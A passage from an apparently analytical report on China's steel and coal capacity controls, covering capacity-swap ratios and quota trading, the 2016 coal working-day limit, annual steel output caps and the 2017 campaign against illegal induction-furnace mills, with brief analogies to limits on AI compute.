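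The 2021 rules covered a wider polluted area, including the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta and several cities in Shanxi, Shandong and Henan. They banned any increase in these regions' total capacity. A company retiring 3 million tonnes of capacity could build 2 million tonnes in these regions or 2.4 million elsewhere, which gave it a good reason to move.

Some projects needed only a 1:1 swap. In 2021 these included:

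- replacing a converter with an electric furnace, if the company also retired the blast furnace and coke ovens that served it
- replacing one electric furnace with another
- renovating a plant without changing the type, size or number of its furnaces
- making iron with hydrogen or by certain other methods that don't use a blast furnace
- building anything in Qinghai or Tibet.

Electric furnaces got easy terms because they mostly melt scrap, which produces far less pollution and carbon dioxide than making iron from ore and coal.

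### The ratio in practice

According to Zhang Longqiang's totals, plans made under all these rules would retire 470 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity and build 430 million, a ratio of about 1.09:1. For ironmaking, they would retire 420 million tonnes and build 380 million, or about 1.11:1. The average swap was much closer to one-for-one than the headline ratio of 1.25:1 because so many plans came under the lax early rules or qualified for an exemption.

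At a 1.1:1 ratio, a new plant running at full capacity produces more than the one it replaced unless the old plant was running above 91% of capacity. The net reduction of 40 million tonnes in steelmaking was about 4% of the country's capacity. China's steel consumption fell by 20.9% between 2020 and 2025, according to a later Economic Daily report, so swaps at these ratios could not have kept capacity in line with demand.

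The swaps did modernise the industry, but mostly with newer versions of the same technology. Caixin counts about 400 million tonnes of new blast-furnace capacity in the plans approved between 2017 and 2024, plus 318 million tonnes of converters and 128 million of electric furnaces. Its totals are a little higher than Zhang's, and both count plans, some of which companies may never have carried out. Caixin also cites research estimating that, to put steel on a path to decarbonisation, China may need to retire about 350 million tonnes of blast-furnace capacity by 2030, nearly as much as officials had just approved.

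The easy terms for electric furnaces changed companies' plans more than they changed steel output. Electric furnaces made up 29% of the new steelmaking capacity in Caixin's count, but their share of output stayed at about 10%, against a target of 15% for 2025. China made 961 million tonnes of steel that year, so electric furnaces produced about 96 million tonnes, less than the capacity of the new ones alone. Companies had either not built many of the new furnaces or not used them much. Favourable swap ratios can help a company get permission for a cleaner furnace, but they don't reduce the cost of running it.

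### How quotas became property

Some companies that wanted to build new furnaces didn't own enough old ones to replace. The rules let them buy quota from companies with furnaces they no longer needed, even in another province, so the right to replace a furnace came to have a value separate from the furnace itself.

A deal in Guizhou shows that companies could divide these rights into small amounts. Guizhou Juxin, a steelmaker, wanted to replace two 35-tonne electric furnaces, together rated at 490,000 tonnes a year, with one 70-tonne furnace rated at 500,000. According to the swap notice, it covered the shortfall with 15,000 tonnes from Guizhou Hexing, which was retiring two furnaces together rated at 520,000 tonnes and needed only 505,000 for its own project. Juxin therefore retired 505,000 tonnes to build 500,000, a ratio of 1.01:1.

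No furnace makes 15,000 tonnes a year, so Juxin acquired capacity that existed only on paper. This creates a risk that two projects will each claim the same part of a furnace. The 2021 rules allowed the owner to split a furnace's quota only when necessary and between at most two buyers. The published notice had to name both buyers or explain why one was still missing, and the old furnace had to be dismantled before the first of the new projects opened. The figures in Hexing's notice add up, and anyone could check them. But a quota without a named buyer could sit unused for years. China Policy's *new steel rules sunset capacity trading, push consolidation* quotes Xiao Bangguo, head of a steel-industry planning institute, on companies that split quotas, moved them between projects and held them for long periods.

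The 2021 rules excluded zombie companies but didn't require a furnace to have run for any minimum time, so a healthy company could also keep an idle furnace for its quota.

By November 2026 quotas had come to resemble land or shares. Shandong Steel, a listed state-owned company, announced that month that it would sell its surplus quota for 4.005 million tonnes of ironmaking and 1.25 million tonnes of steelmaking to its subsidiary in Rizhao, a port on the Yellow Sea. The sale includes no equipment, and a professional valuer will set the price. In its stock-exchange filing, the company says that it has clear title to the quota, that no lender holds it as security and that no court has frozen it.

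The price matters even though the buyer is a subsidiary, because Baosteel owns 48.6% of the Rizhao company and would bear almost half the cost of any overpayment. The amount of ironmaking quota looks carefully chosen. At a swap ratio of 1.5:1, 4.005 million tonnes of quota permits 2.67 million tonnes of new capacity, exactly the rating of a 3,200-cubic-metre blast furnace in the 2021 table.

Sales like this help steel production move to the coast, where ore arrives and steel leaves by ship. The 2021 rules encouraged this in Shandong, because inland Jinan was on the list of polluted cities and coastal Rizhao was not. In neighbouring Hebei, Dialogue Earth credits the swap policy with helping to concentrate the industry. The province had 123 steel companies in 2011 and 39 by 2024, and the ten largest held 70% of its capacity. The closure quotas and bankruptcies must account for some of the fall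 in the number of companies.

The ratio also affects what a quota is worth. If a company will pay up to 1 billion yuan for the right to build 2 million tonnes of capacity, at 1.25:1 it needs 2.5 million tonnes of quota and can pay up to 400 yuan per tonne. At 1.5:1 it needs 3 million tonnes and can pay only about 333 yuan per tonne. Everyone who holds quota therefore loses when the government raises the ratio, and has a reason to lobby against the increase or to get a plan approved before it.

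### The suspension of August 2024

On 20 August 2024 MIIT told every province to stop publishing new swap plans from 23 August. It would treat any province that continued as having illegally added capacity and hold it up as a bad example, according to SteelOrbis' *China's MIIT suspends steel capacity replacement* (2024). This was the second halt to new plans, after one the government imposed in January 2020, before it wrote the 2021 rules.

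Zhang (2024), writing for S&P Global, thought the suspension came too late to have much effect. The timing supports that view, since approvals had peaked between 2017 and 2019 and companies that already had approval could still build. If anything, the suspension made their approvals more valuable, because nobody could get a new one.

In a September 2025 steel work plan, MIIT and other ministries promised a revised rule with larger reductions, Huanqiu reported. MIIT's draft, *Implementation Measures for Capacity Replacement in the Steel Industry* (2025), followed in October.

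### The rules in force since 2026

MIIT's final rules, issued on 18 May 2026, raise the standard ratio to at least 1.5:1 nationwide. *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules* (2026), by the metals-market data company SMM, predicts that the single ratio will curb expansion in regions that used to have easier terms. The single ratio also removes the reward for moving out of a polluted region, although the 2025 work plan still supported such moves.

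Other changes deal with the weaknesses of the earlier rules.

**Idle plant.** The draft rules disqualified any furnace from capacity swaps if it had run for fewer than 90 days a year in two consecutive years. Caixin reports that the final rules exclude long-idled capacity. Under a limit like the draft's, an owner could keep a furnace eligible by running it for 90 days every other year, but that would cost more than leaving it cold.

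A swap plan now lasts 24 months, which limits hoarding. Within that time the company must register the project, pass its energy, carbon and environmental reviews and start construction. Plans published before the suspension get 24 months from the start of the new rules. Any part of a split quota that still has no project by then lapses. Shanghai used similar deadlines when it gave out energy quota for data centres.

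**Disguised capacity.** Stainless-steel makers may use induction furnaces to melt alloys, but the number and size of these furnaces must match their main equipment. According to MIIT's explanation of the rules, companies might otherwise call a furnace an alloy melter and use it to make more steel.

From May 2028, a company won't be able to buy quota from an unrelated company. To get the quota, it will have to merge with the company that owns the old furnaces or buy control of that company. The draft would have ended trading at the start of 2027, so quota holders gained more than a year to sell.

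Mergers also get the lower ratio of 1.25:1. With 3 million tonnes of old capacity, a company can build 2 million tonnes on the standard terms and 2.4 million after a merger. MIIT expected companies to fake mergers to get the lower ratio, so the buyer must take real control of the other company and make the corresponding legal changes. A group can't qualify by splitting its own workshops into separate companies and merging them again, or by merging its existing subsidiaries. If a group runs ironmaking and steelmaking on one site through different subsidiaries, a buyer must take both.

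Ending the sale of quotas separately from the companies that hold them should make double claims and hoarding harder, because each quota stays with a company that owns or recently owned a furnace. It also favours large companies. Liu Ru, a Mysteel analyst cited by China Policy, expects big state-owned groups to lead a wave of mergers and take over regional private capacity cheaply. A newcomer with a better process but no old furnaces will have to buy an existing steelmaker before it can build anything. A compute allowance with the same rule would make a start-up buy a rival before it could get any chips, which would strongly protect established AI companies.

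Some projects can still swap capacity 1:1, including electric furnaces that make high-end special steel by certain processes and low-carbon projects that cut emissions by at least 60%, according to Economic Daily. These exemptions are narrower than the 2021 ones for new technology, since a project using hydrogen now has to cut carbon by a stated amount.

It is too early to judge the results. Caixin found that, nearly a month after the rules took effect, no company had announced an entirely new swap plan. With demand falling and profits thin, few steelmakers wanted to build, so the higher ratio may matter less now than it would have in 2017, when approvals were near their peak.

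### Swaps between coal mines

The few new coal mines that the State Council still allowed after 2016 also needed swaps. Owners of closing mines could sell quota to companies that wanted to open or expand mines, including in other provinces. Coal companies, unlike steelmakers, can't relocate away from their raw material, so trade between provinces helped production shift from small or worked-out mines to the big coalfields of northern China.

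The government relaxed the system when coal ran short. In July 2021, two months before that autumn's power cuts, the NDRC let mines raise their approved capacity first and find the quota to cover it afterwards. This got coal to power stations sooner, but it gave up the leverage officials have in steel, where a new plant can't open until the old one is gone. Once a mine has expanded and power stations depend on its coal, officials will find it hard to order the mine to cut back if it hasn't found the quota.

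## Limits on output instead of capacity

A steel company that gave up one furnace to meet a closure quota could work its other furnaces harder. China has also tried limiting output directly. In 2016 it cut the number of days coal mines could work, and since 2021 it has tried to stop yearly steel output from growing.

### A shorter year for coal mines

Document 7, the 2016 order for the coal closures, also required officials to recalculate each mine's approved capacity using no more than 276 working days a year, according to an IEA summary. The usual figure had been 330. The approved capacity of a mine that could dig 10,000 tonnes a day therefore fell 16%, from 3.3 million tonnes a year to 2.76 million, though the mine kept all its equipment. Every mine lost the same share, however safe or efficient it was.

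Mines began applying the limit in April. In June China produced 277.5 million tonnes of coal, 16.6% less than a year earlier (Platts, *China's June coal output falls 17% on year to 277.54 million mt*, 2016). Shanxi's output from January to November fell 15.2% (Xinhua, *Shanxi coal output down 15.2% in Jan-Nov*, 2016), so the province's mines seem to have followed the rule quite closely.

Many companies were content to comply. CRU estimated that the shorter year raised costs at a sample of mines by 9%, because they sold less coal but still had to pay for their equipment. Over the same period, coal prices rose by up to 30%. The rule worked much like a government-run cartel, with the usual weakness that each mine would earn most by digging more while the others held back. In *Unintended consequences of China's coal capacity cut policy* (2018), Shi, Rioux and Galkin expect that large state companies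 complied the most, because their managers' careers were at stake, and small local mines the least.

### Who could produce more, and in what order

By September coal was running short. The NDRC prepared three levels of response, each tied to the price of coal at the ports around the Bohai Sea in northern China. Shi and colleagues list them:

| Price that triggered the response (yuan a tonne) | Who could produce more | Extra output a day (tonnes) |
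|---|---|---|
| 460 | 53 mines in the four main coal provinces | 200,000 |
| 480 | 66 mines in eight provinces | 300,000 |
| 500 | 74 "advanced" mines across the country | 500,000 |

*74 coal companies get OK to boost production* (Fan, Lai and Chen, 2016) reports that the top level required a price above 500 yuan for two weeks. The second and third levels were to end once the price fell 10 yuan below the trigger. Larger and safer mines were the first allowed to raise output, and small mines had to keep to 276 days.

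The price soon passed all three triggers:

| Date in 2016 | Port price (yuan a tonne) | Limit on mines |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | 371 | 330 days |
| September | 550 | 276 days, but selected mines could add 300,000 tonnes a day from early in the month and 500,000 from late in the month |
| 19 October | 577 | As in September, but some safe and efficient mines could work between 276 and 330 days |
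| Mid-November | Up to 750 | 330 days for every mine that met safety standards |

*An Analysis of Coal Price Trends in China* (Wu, Qin and Ren, 2016) gives the January and October prices, and *China's Coal Market Ends Volatile Year*, from Radio Free Asia, gives the other two. The November figure is for spot sales, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

Even the top level of extra output would have restored less than half of what China had lost, since output in the first nine months was 290 million tonnes lower than a year earlier, or about 1.1 million tonnes a day. Permission to dig more also didn't guarantee more coal. Shenhua, the largest producer, raised its September output by 14.4% from a year earlier, but Fickling observed in *Why We Missed the Coal Spike* (2016) that the promised surge in supply had not arrived. China's daily output was 1.5% lower in October than in September,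 according to *China relaxes coal mining restrictions as supply tightens*.

The NDRC misjudged how long the shortage would last. On 13 October it said the rapid price rise had no market basis and could not continue. It pointed out that the day limit and a crackdown on illegal mining were holding back about 1 billion tonnes of capacity, some of which it could release as needed. Five weeks later it let all mines that met safety standards operate on a 330-day year until the heating season ended in March, as Caixin's *Mining Restrictions Eased to Prevent Winter Coal Price Surge* (2016) reported.

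The limit was one of several causes of the price rise. Wu and colleagues, who work at a Chinese coal research institute, estimate that a 100-million-tonne fall in supply raises the price by 66 yuan, and that an equal fall in consumption lowers it by 94 yuan. In the first nine months of 2016, output fell by 290 million tonnes and consumption by 68 million. On those figures the price should have risen by about 127 yuan, but by 19 October it had risen by 206. The rest could be due to the hot summer, flooded railways, stricter rules on overloaded lorries, and hoarding by traders. This division is rough, partly because it ignores imports, but it supports the institute's view that government policy was the main cause.

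The port price was also a poor guide to conditions inland. Guizhou, in the south-west, already had some of the most expensive coal in the country, and in December its government began subsidising local coal output and purchases from other provinces. A trigger that suited the northern ports could take effect much too late for Guizhou.

### The wrong kind of limit, or too large a one?

Shi and colleagues used a model of China's coal supply to separate the effect of the limit on working days from that of the mine closures. They counted only 125 million (43%) of the 290 million tonnes of capacity officially closed in 2016, because a survey had found that much of the rest was idle or belonged to zombie companies.

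| | Capacity removed (million tonnes a year) | Rise in average coal price | Rise in total cost of supplying coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures only | 125 | 11% | 1.4% |
| Day limit only | 690 | 65% | 7.6% |
| Both | 815 | 138% | 12% |

The paper correctly concludes that the limit on working days caused most of the disruption, but the limit also removed five and a half times as much capacity as closing mines did. For each million tonnes removed, the two measures raised prices and costs by nearly the same amount. The model is therefore better evidence that the cut was too large than that shortening the working year is worse than closing mines.

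The model covers a single year and fills any shortage with expensive fuel oil, so its price rises are not forecasts. If every mine had obeyed both rules, Chinese mines and permitted imports could not have met demand. In reality, some combination of cheating, unreported coal and shrinking stocks must have closed the gap, and stocks of coal for power stations did fall by 100 million tonnes between January and October.

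In the model, the price rises by 47% instead of 138% if small mines ignore the day limit and provincial companies half obey it. It rises by only 20% if the advanced mines are exempt. The NDRC was therefore right to release these mines first, but it should have released more of their capacity.

### What the NDRC changed afterwards

Zhang Xiaoqiang, a former deputy head of the NDRC, later said it had been wrong to close mines and limit working days at the same time. In January 2017 Lian Weiliang, also a deputy head, said mines should keep to 276 days, but the government could easily lift the limit temporarily when demand rose. Mines could produce about 600 million tonnes more a year by working 330 days instead of 276, according to China Daily, so the limit would in effect create a large reserve. Lian also wanted mines and their customers to sign long-term contracts, and wanted minimum and maximum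 levels for stocks.

By March the NDRC was more cautious still. It said it would not force large output cuts if prices stayed stable, and it let provinces decide whether to restrict inefficient mines, as Meng and Mason report in *Beijing to avoid radical coal shift after 2016 turmoil*. Coal then cost about 650 yuan a tonne. An analyst they quote thought the government would not cut output while prices were above 600 yuan, and would consider cuts only if prices fell below 500. By 2018 the standard for legal mines was 330 days again, except for those with special safety requirements.

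When coal ran short again in 2021, the government used the same control in the opposite direction. It let mines raise their approved capacity, then ordered them to produce more. Approved capacity is also the legal limit on a mine's output, so raising it on paper could bring more coal within weeks from mines with spare equipment, but not from mines that had closed permanently.

### Steel and the previous year's output

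Also in 2021, the government asked that China's crude steel output not exceed the previous year's, in order to limit carbon emissions. According to Reuters' *China pledges to control steel output during 2026-2030 period* (2025), the policy ended the growth of steel output. The government has said it will keep controlling output until 2030.

The simplest way to divide such a limit is to apply it to each province and mill, so that none may produce more than it did the year before. This needs no formula and little bargaining, but it favours whoever produced most. Suppose two mills can each make 5 million tonnes a year. Last year one ran at full capacity, while the other cut its output to 3.5 million because steel was selling at a loss. This year the first may make 5 million tonnes and the second only 3.5 million, even if the second is cleaner and cheaper to run.

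The rule also makes it risky to cut output in a bad year. If the second mill drops to 3 million tonnes, that becomes its limit for the following year. Both mills therefore have a reason to keep producing when demand is weak, which pushes prices down further. If a compute limit were based on last year's chip-hours, AI companies would likewise run their chips on work of little value to protect next year's share.

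A yearly limit that arrives late causes another problem, because a mill that expects restrictions but doesn't know its figure will want to produce as much as it can before enforcement starts. If it makes 2.8 million tonnes by the end of June and then receives a limit of 5 million for the year, it must produce 21% less in the second half than in the first. In March 2026, five years after the policy began, Zhao Minge, the chairman of the large state-owned steelmaker Shougang, asked the government to issue the national target in the first quarter so that mills could plan for it, according to SteelOrbis' *China's crude steel output down 3.6 percent in January-February 2026*.

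Reported output is a weak basis for enforcement too, because a mill near its limit gains by leaving some steel out of its reports. Even before there was a national limit to evade, statisticians had to add 39 million tonnes to their figure for 2017. An inspector could compare a mill's reports with its purchases of ore and electricity, but that takes much more work than checking whether a furnace exists.

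### Output control and the campaign against price wars

Since July 2025 the main purpose of output control has shifted from limiting carbon emissions to supporting profits. That month the government began a campaign against "involution", its term for competition in which companies cut prices and overproduce until nobody gains. The campaign covers electric vehicles and solar panels as well as steel. A two-year steel plan that September called for precise control of both capacity and output, according to Argus. MNI's *China Sets 4% Steel Growth Goal, Bans New Capacity* reports that the plan would also treat companies differently and steer resources towards the leading ones. That would correct some of the unfairness of basing limits on last year's output, but it also gives officials more room for favouritism.

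China's steel output fell by 4.4% in 2025, to 961 million tonnes. But apparent consumption, which is output plus imports minus exports, fell by 7.1%, to 829 million, according to SteelOrbis' *CISA signals stricter capacity controls for China's steel sector*. Those figures imply that net exports grew from roughly 113 million tonnes to 132 million. A limit tied to last year's output can be easy to meet in a shrinking market and still leave too much steel.

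The same thing happened in the first half of 2026, when output fell by 3% and consumption by 3.6%. Lee (2026) reports in *Chinese steel cuts raise hopes for Korean steelmakers* that by September stocks at the major steelmakers had reached 16 million tonnes, the most in three years, and the steel association was urging about 45 mills to match production to their orders. South Korea, meanwhile, was seeking to extend its anti-dumping duties on Chinese steel beams.

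On 15 September, the China Iron and Steel Association told the whole industry that output control was the most effective response to the slump. It asked mills to condemn overproduction and make sure they met the annual target, which suggests that some were exceeding their limits. Output that month was 73.59 million tonnes, 0.1% more than a year earlier (李, 2026, *中钢协：9月全国生产粗钢7359万吨，同比增长0.1%*). The appeal came halfway through the month, so September's output isn't a fair test of it, but the association had been asking for strict control since at least April. An appeal doesn't change the fact that a mill that cuts alone loses sales to its rivals.

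The NDRC's 2026 plan also requires orderly cuts in steel capacity, according to Mysteel. As long as mills can make far more steel than they can sell, officials have to hold output down every year.

### Choosing between the two limits

| | Limit on output | Limit on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months | Months or years, and little effect while idle plants close |
| Reversal | A new notice, if the plant still works | Requires rebuilding |
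| Checking | Continuous records of production | Inspection of equipment |
| Effect on prices | Immediate if the limit is tight | Small until closures reach working plants |
| Efficient producers | Lose output along with the rest unless exempt | Can run at full capacity if officials close the right plants |

Output limits clearly worked faster than capacity closures in 2016, when coal was subject to both and steel only to closures. In the first nine months, coal output fell by 10.5% while steel output rose by 0.4%, according to figures the NDRC gave that October. Demand explains little of this difference, since coal consumption fell by 2.4% and steel consumption by 0.8%.

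An output limit works quickly partly because nobody has to dismantle anything or find new jobs for workers. This also makes it easy to set the limit too tight, as the NDRC did. Closing 690 million tonnes of working coal mine capacity in one spring would have been impossible, and the attempt would have met resistance long before it caused a shortage.

An output limit that is easy to reverse is useful in an emergency, but it is also less credible. In early 2017 coal futures rose because traders thought the 276-day rule might return after the winter, so companies had to guess at policy as well as demand. The danger would be greater for a compute allowance under a treaty, because a country that had agreed to run its AI chips for fewer hours could break the agreement overnight, without first having to replace chips it had given up.

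Output limits are usually harder on efficient producers than capacity cuts are. Suppose a province has 25 mines of equal size and needs to cut production by 16%. It can close the four worst and let the others work a full year, or make all 25 work a shorter one. Shortening the year leaves every mine paying for idle equipment, and the higher price that follows the cut helps the four worst stay in business. Closing the four worst is better only if officials can tell which they are and are willing to close them, and in steel officials were often unwilling.

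## Inspection campaigns and hidden steel capacity

Closure quotas and output limits depend on the government knowing which mills exist. In 2016, China's official figures left out hundreds of mills. These mills made induction-furnace steel, or ditiaogang, by melting scrap in small electric furnaces, and sold much of it as reinforcing bar for buildings. The government tried to close all of them in the first half of 2017.

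An induction furnace melts scrap but does little to refine it, so the maker can't properly control what the steel contains. Jiang (2016) reported for Xinhua that some of this steel would snap if thrown on the ground.

### Why the quotas missed these mills

Li Xinchuang, the steel planner, told Jiang that the government had marked induction furnaces for elimination ten years earlier, but that they had spread out of control. Part of the problem was that illegal furnaces had no approved capacity, so they were missing from the figures officials used to divide the steel closures. After the central government refused to count closed induction furnaces towards the quotas, provinces also had less reason to look for hidden ones.

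Furnace owners left few records. According to Tan (2017), they tended to buy and sell without invoices, employed few permanent staff, and allegedly put forged labels from well-known steelmakers on their bars. Some took their furnaces apart before an inspection and reassembled them afterwards. Others installed bigger furnaces or added refining equipment to avoid closure, though the steel association said this equipment was often for show.

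The furnaces were also small and cheap to replace. *Latest developments in steelmaking capacity*, a report for the OECD (Hijikata, 2020), puts the usual output of one furnace at 50,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Electric arc furnaces, the standard legal equipment for melting scrap, start at about 200,000. Jiang found that owners in Jiangsu had mostly paid for their mills with their own money and investments from relatives and friends.

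Local governments had little reason to act. Lu (2017), in *Induction furnaces closures limited upside for hot metal production*, an analysis for CRU, says officials had ignored induction furnaces because expensive scrap kept their output low and dismantling so many scattered furnaces seemed too costly. By 2016 market conditions had changed. A mill that sold without invoices probably paid less tax than a legal one, but it still brought its county jobs and some revenue. If the county closed it, the business would probably go to a legal mill elsewhere. The central government, however, would collect more tax if legal mills took over the sales.

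### Anfeng and Huada

The campaign grew out of the case of Huada Iron and Steel, a company in northern Jiangsu that had illegally made up to 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel and sold it for 640 million yuan. After the case became public in July 2016, local officials demolished the company's production lines. According to the Chinese government's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016), inspectors then found 63 illegal mills in Jiangsu with a combined capacity of 12.33 million tonnes, about seventy times Huada's illegal output.

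Anfeng Iron and Steel, in Hebei, had broken a different rule by building ironmaking equipment without permission while the government was banning any net addition to capacity. The Hebei government had also failed to send Beijing a required report.

The State Council announced punishments in both cases on 30 December 2016. In Jiangsu, Ma Qiulin, a vice-governor, received a demerit, and the State Council held 111 officials accountable. In Hebei, it gave a warning to Zhang Jiehui, also a vice-governor, and held 20 officials accountable. The vice-governors' penalties were mild, since neither man lost his post in the announcement. But governors elsewhere could now see that an illegal mill might damage the careers of officials far above the county level.

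### Six months to the deadline

The announcement came while provinces were drawing up lists of their own illegal mills. Four days earlier, in their *Supplementary notice on resolutely restricting illegal new production capacity* (2016), the NDRC and other agencies had given each province until 20 January 2017 to name every company that had added capacity illegally, made induction-furnace steel or restarted closed plant, and to say how and when it would deal with each one. Officials who hid a mill would be personally liable if a tip-off or press report later exposed it. This made it riskier for local officials to leave out an illegal mill than to report it, although reporting one had mostly made trouble for them until then.

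Owners still doubted that the government would go through with it. Xu Lejiang, a vice-minister at MIIT, said in January that producers thought a total ban unlikely because of the damage it would do to certain plants, and that inspectors found local enforcement "worrisome", according to a Chinese government (2017) report. The government then put pressure on the mills from several directions. Most of these dates come from Tan's *Timeline* (2017):

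| Date in 2017 | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Higher electricity prices for mills due to close |
| 10 January | Deadline of 30 June announced, with 12 inspection teams already sent out |
| 13 January | Ban on selling scrap to induction-furnace mills |
| 15 February | Ban on bank loans to them |
| 23 February | Steel association's list of permitted uses for induction furnaces |
| 30 June | All induction-furnace steelmaking to end |

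Some of these measures probably mattered more than others. MIIT added the scrap ban to its rules for the scrap-processing industry, so it would have affected registered dealers more than informal ones. Mills that already traded without invoices could look for sellers who did the same. The loan ban can't have had much effect on owners who had borrowed from relatives.

The list of permitted uses was essential because foundries use the same furnaces legally. SMM's *China Defines Intermediate Frequency Furnaces for Elimination* (2017) reported that five industry associations agreed on which uses to permit. Companies could keep induction furnaces for casting, for certain special steels and ferroalloys, and for stainless and high-alloy steel. Every other steelmaker had to give them up, even if the furnace was new and had pollution controls, so inspectors did not have to argue over the merits of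 each mill.

MIIT declared in July that the country had met the deadline, according to SMM's *MIIT* (2017).

### What inspectors could observe

Mills without invoices still used a lot of electricity. Melting a tonne of scrap in an induction furnace takes roughly 600 kilowatt-hours, so a mill making 200,000 tonnes a year would draw about 14 megawatts on average, not much less than one of Shanghai's 18-megawatt data centres. The local grid company knows who uses that much power and can cut them off. Jiang reported that by late December 2016 a grid company in Jiangsu had cut off power to the illegal mills in Xinyi, Huada's home city.

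In November 2017 the city government of Fushun, in Liaoning, showed how to turn these clues into a routine:

- The grid company reports each month how much electricity every steel-related firm has used. For the largest users it also reports the change from the month before. District officials then check on site.
- Districts keep a register of foundries that own induction furnaces and visit them regularly.
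- Building and transport officials look for induction-furnace steel on construction sites and trace it back to the maker.
- The business registry looks for companies with words such as "steelmaking" in their names.
- Each district runs a public hotline for tip-offs and sends the city a report every month.

The foundry register matters because a foundry can legally own a furnace and use it to make illegal steel at night. An inspector who sees only the furnace can't tell whether this is happening, but a sudden rise in the foundry's power bill might reveal it.

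The NDRC also announced in January 2017 that it would use satellites for the first time to watch steel producers. Under the 2018 steel work plan, officials watched closed sites by satellite to catch restarts. The NDRC's 2020 plan used infrared images, which show heat, and power data from the two national grid companies. A hot roof at a mill that closed years ago is much stronger evidence of a restart than a photograph showing that the building still stands.

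Even so, a factory in Ningxia escaped notice for eight months. In August 2017 a ferroalloy maker began building a plant that would also produce steel, which it described as a by-product of processing manganese slag. The project had no capacity swap and none of the required environmental, safety or energy approvals. The county had registered it ten days before work started, but according to a national circular of May 2018, officials stopped construction only after a tip-off in April 2018. By then the company had spent 199 million yuan and nearly finished the foundations and steel frame. The circular praised public tip-offs as clearly effective, which is fair, but the case also shows that the county had done little to monitor the project.

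### When a furnace counts as closed

Officials could either seal a furnace or dismantle it. In February 2017, Hongtai Steel in Jiangsu sealed ten furnaces with a combined capacity of 2 million tonnes a year and promised never to restart them. It had until the end of the month to dismantle them. The 2018 plan allowed owners to seal other steel equipment that they couldn't dismantle at once, but only with the province's consent.

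Sealing a furnace does little to prevent its reuse, because the owner still has a working furnace and can break the seal when prices rise. The OECD therefore counts a closure as permanent only if the equipment has been dismantled and scrapped or made permanently unusable. Scrapping matters for induction furnaces because some owners routinely rebuilt dismantled ones.

National teams then checked the provinces' results. One team spent 15 to 19 August 2017 in Xinjiang, where 24 plants had dismantled 5 million tonnes of capacity, according to SMM's *Xinjiang “Ditiao” Steel Elimination Passes National Checks* (2017). If the team visited every plant, it covered about five a day in a region three times the size of France, which left time to see whether each furnace was gone but not to go through each company's books.

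In 2020, the city of Yangjiang, in Guangdong, set out a more careful procedure for stainless-steel mills. The mills had to remove their induction furnaces by the end of August. Several city departments and outside experts would inspect the sites by 10 September and report to the province, according to Kallanish's *Yangjiang to dismantle induction furnaces*.

Dismantled furnaces can also be shipped abroad. Hijikata cites press reports that equipment from closed Chinese mills had turned up in Indonesia and the Philippines. In January 2018, a South-East Asian steel council asked governments in the region to ban such imports. The trade figures are inconclusive. China's exports of electric induction furnaces stayed at around 1,000 tonnes a year until 2017 and rose only to about 1,300 in 2018. Exports of non-electric furnaces jumped from under 10,000 tonnes in 2016 to over 40,000 in 2018, while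 their price per tonne fell sharply, as one would expect of second-hand equipment. But those exports would include induction furnaces only if exporters had mislabelled them.

### Checking the 140 million tonnes

The official total kept growing. In July 2017 the figure was 120 million tonnes, as in Asian Metal's *120 million tons of substandard steel products capacity prohibited* (2017), and by early 2018 MIIT was reporting 140 million, according to Mabashi (2018), in *Recent developments in steelmaking capacity*. Hijikata calls the number extremely difficult to verify, because nobody had reliable figures for these furnaces while they were running. The estimates from around the time of the campaign are mostly much lower:

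| Source | Capacity (million tonnes a year) | Yearly output (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | 70–80 | 25.5 |
| Tan | 80–120 | 30–50 |
| Jiang | About 100 | |
| MIIT, total closed | 140 | |

Provincial results allow a rough check of the national figure of 140 million tonnes. Jiangsu's 63 mills, Xinjiang's 24 and the 37 companies that SteelOrbis reports for Shandong had a combined capacity of about 24 million tonnes, an average of 194,000 tonnes each. At that size, 140 million tonnes would take about 720 mills, which is plausible for a country of China's size but doesn't show that each mill could make as much as officials recorded. Hunan counted 3.45 million tonnes from 88 furnaces, according to Kallanish's *Hunan details mislabelled steel capacity closures for 2017* (2018), or 39,000 tonnes per furnace, compared with 200,000 at Hongtai.

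Inspectors may have found mills that analysts had missed. Local officials also had reason to report large numbers once the campaign became a political priority. In either case, the campaign cut actual steel output by much less than 140 million tonnes, because many of the furnaces ran part-time or not at all.

Scrap use provides another way to estimate the lost output. Chinese steelmakers' recorded use of scrap rose by 64% in 2017, to 147.9 million tonnes. Recycling Magazine's *Statistical anomaly explains China’s soaring scrap usage* (2018) reports an explanation from BIR, an international recycling association. According to BIR, induction furnaces used about 60 million tonnes of unrecorded scrap in 2016, and most of this supply went to legal mills once the furnaces closed. At the ratio Lu uses, 60 million tonnes of scrap would make about 53 million tonnes of steel.

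But recorded scrap use rose by 57.8 million tonnes and China exported another 2.2 million, a total of exactly 60 million, so BIR may have derived its estimate from the increase. If so, the estimate is probably too high for the scrap that moved from the furnaces to other buyers in 2017, because the furnaces were still running for part of that year and legal mills may have used more scrap for other reasons. The increase still shows that tens of millions of tonnes moved into the records.

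### Why recorded output rose

China's recorded steel output reached a new high of 2.44 million tonnes a day in June 2017, the last month before the ban took full effect, according to SMM's *China Crude Steel Daily Output Hits New Record in June* (2017). To outsiders, the capacity cuts seemed to have failed. The Bank of Finland's China researchers titled their report *Despite orders to cut overcapacity in steel production, China's first-half output increases* (2017).

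Much of the increase came from customers switching suppliers. If a builder who used to buy 1,000 tonnes of bar from an illegal mill buys it from a legal one, recorded output rises by 1,000 tonnes, although the country makes and uses no more steel. Marcus and Villa (2018), in *Analyzing Chinese Steelmaking Data*, tried to correct for this:

| Million tonnes | 2016 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
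| Domestic demand in recorded figures | 718 | 777 | +8.2% |
| Estimated uncounted induction-furnace steel | 60 | 20 | |
| Demand including uncounted steel | 778 | 797 | +2.4% |

On these figures, more than two-thirds of the apparent growth in demand was previously unrecorded steel. Marcus and Villa stress that nobody knows the true output of the furnaces, and their figure for 2016 is more than twice Lu's estimate.

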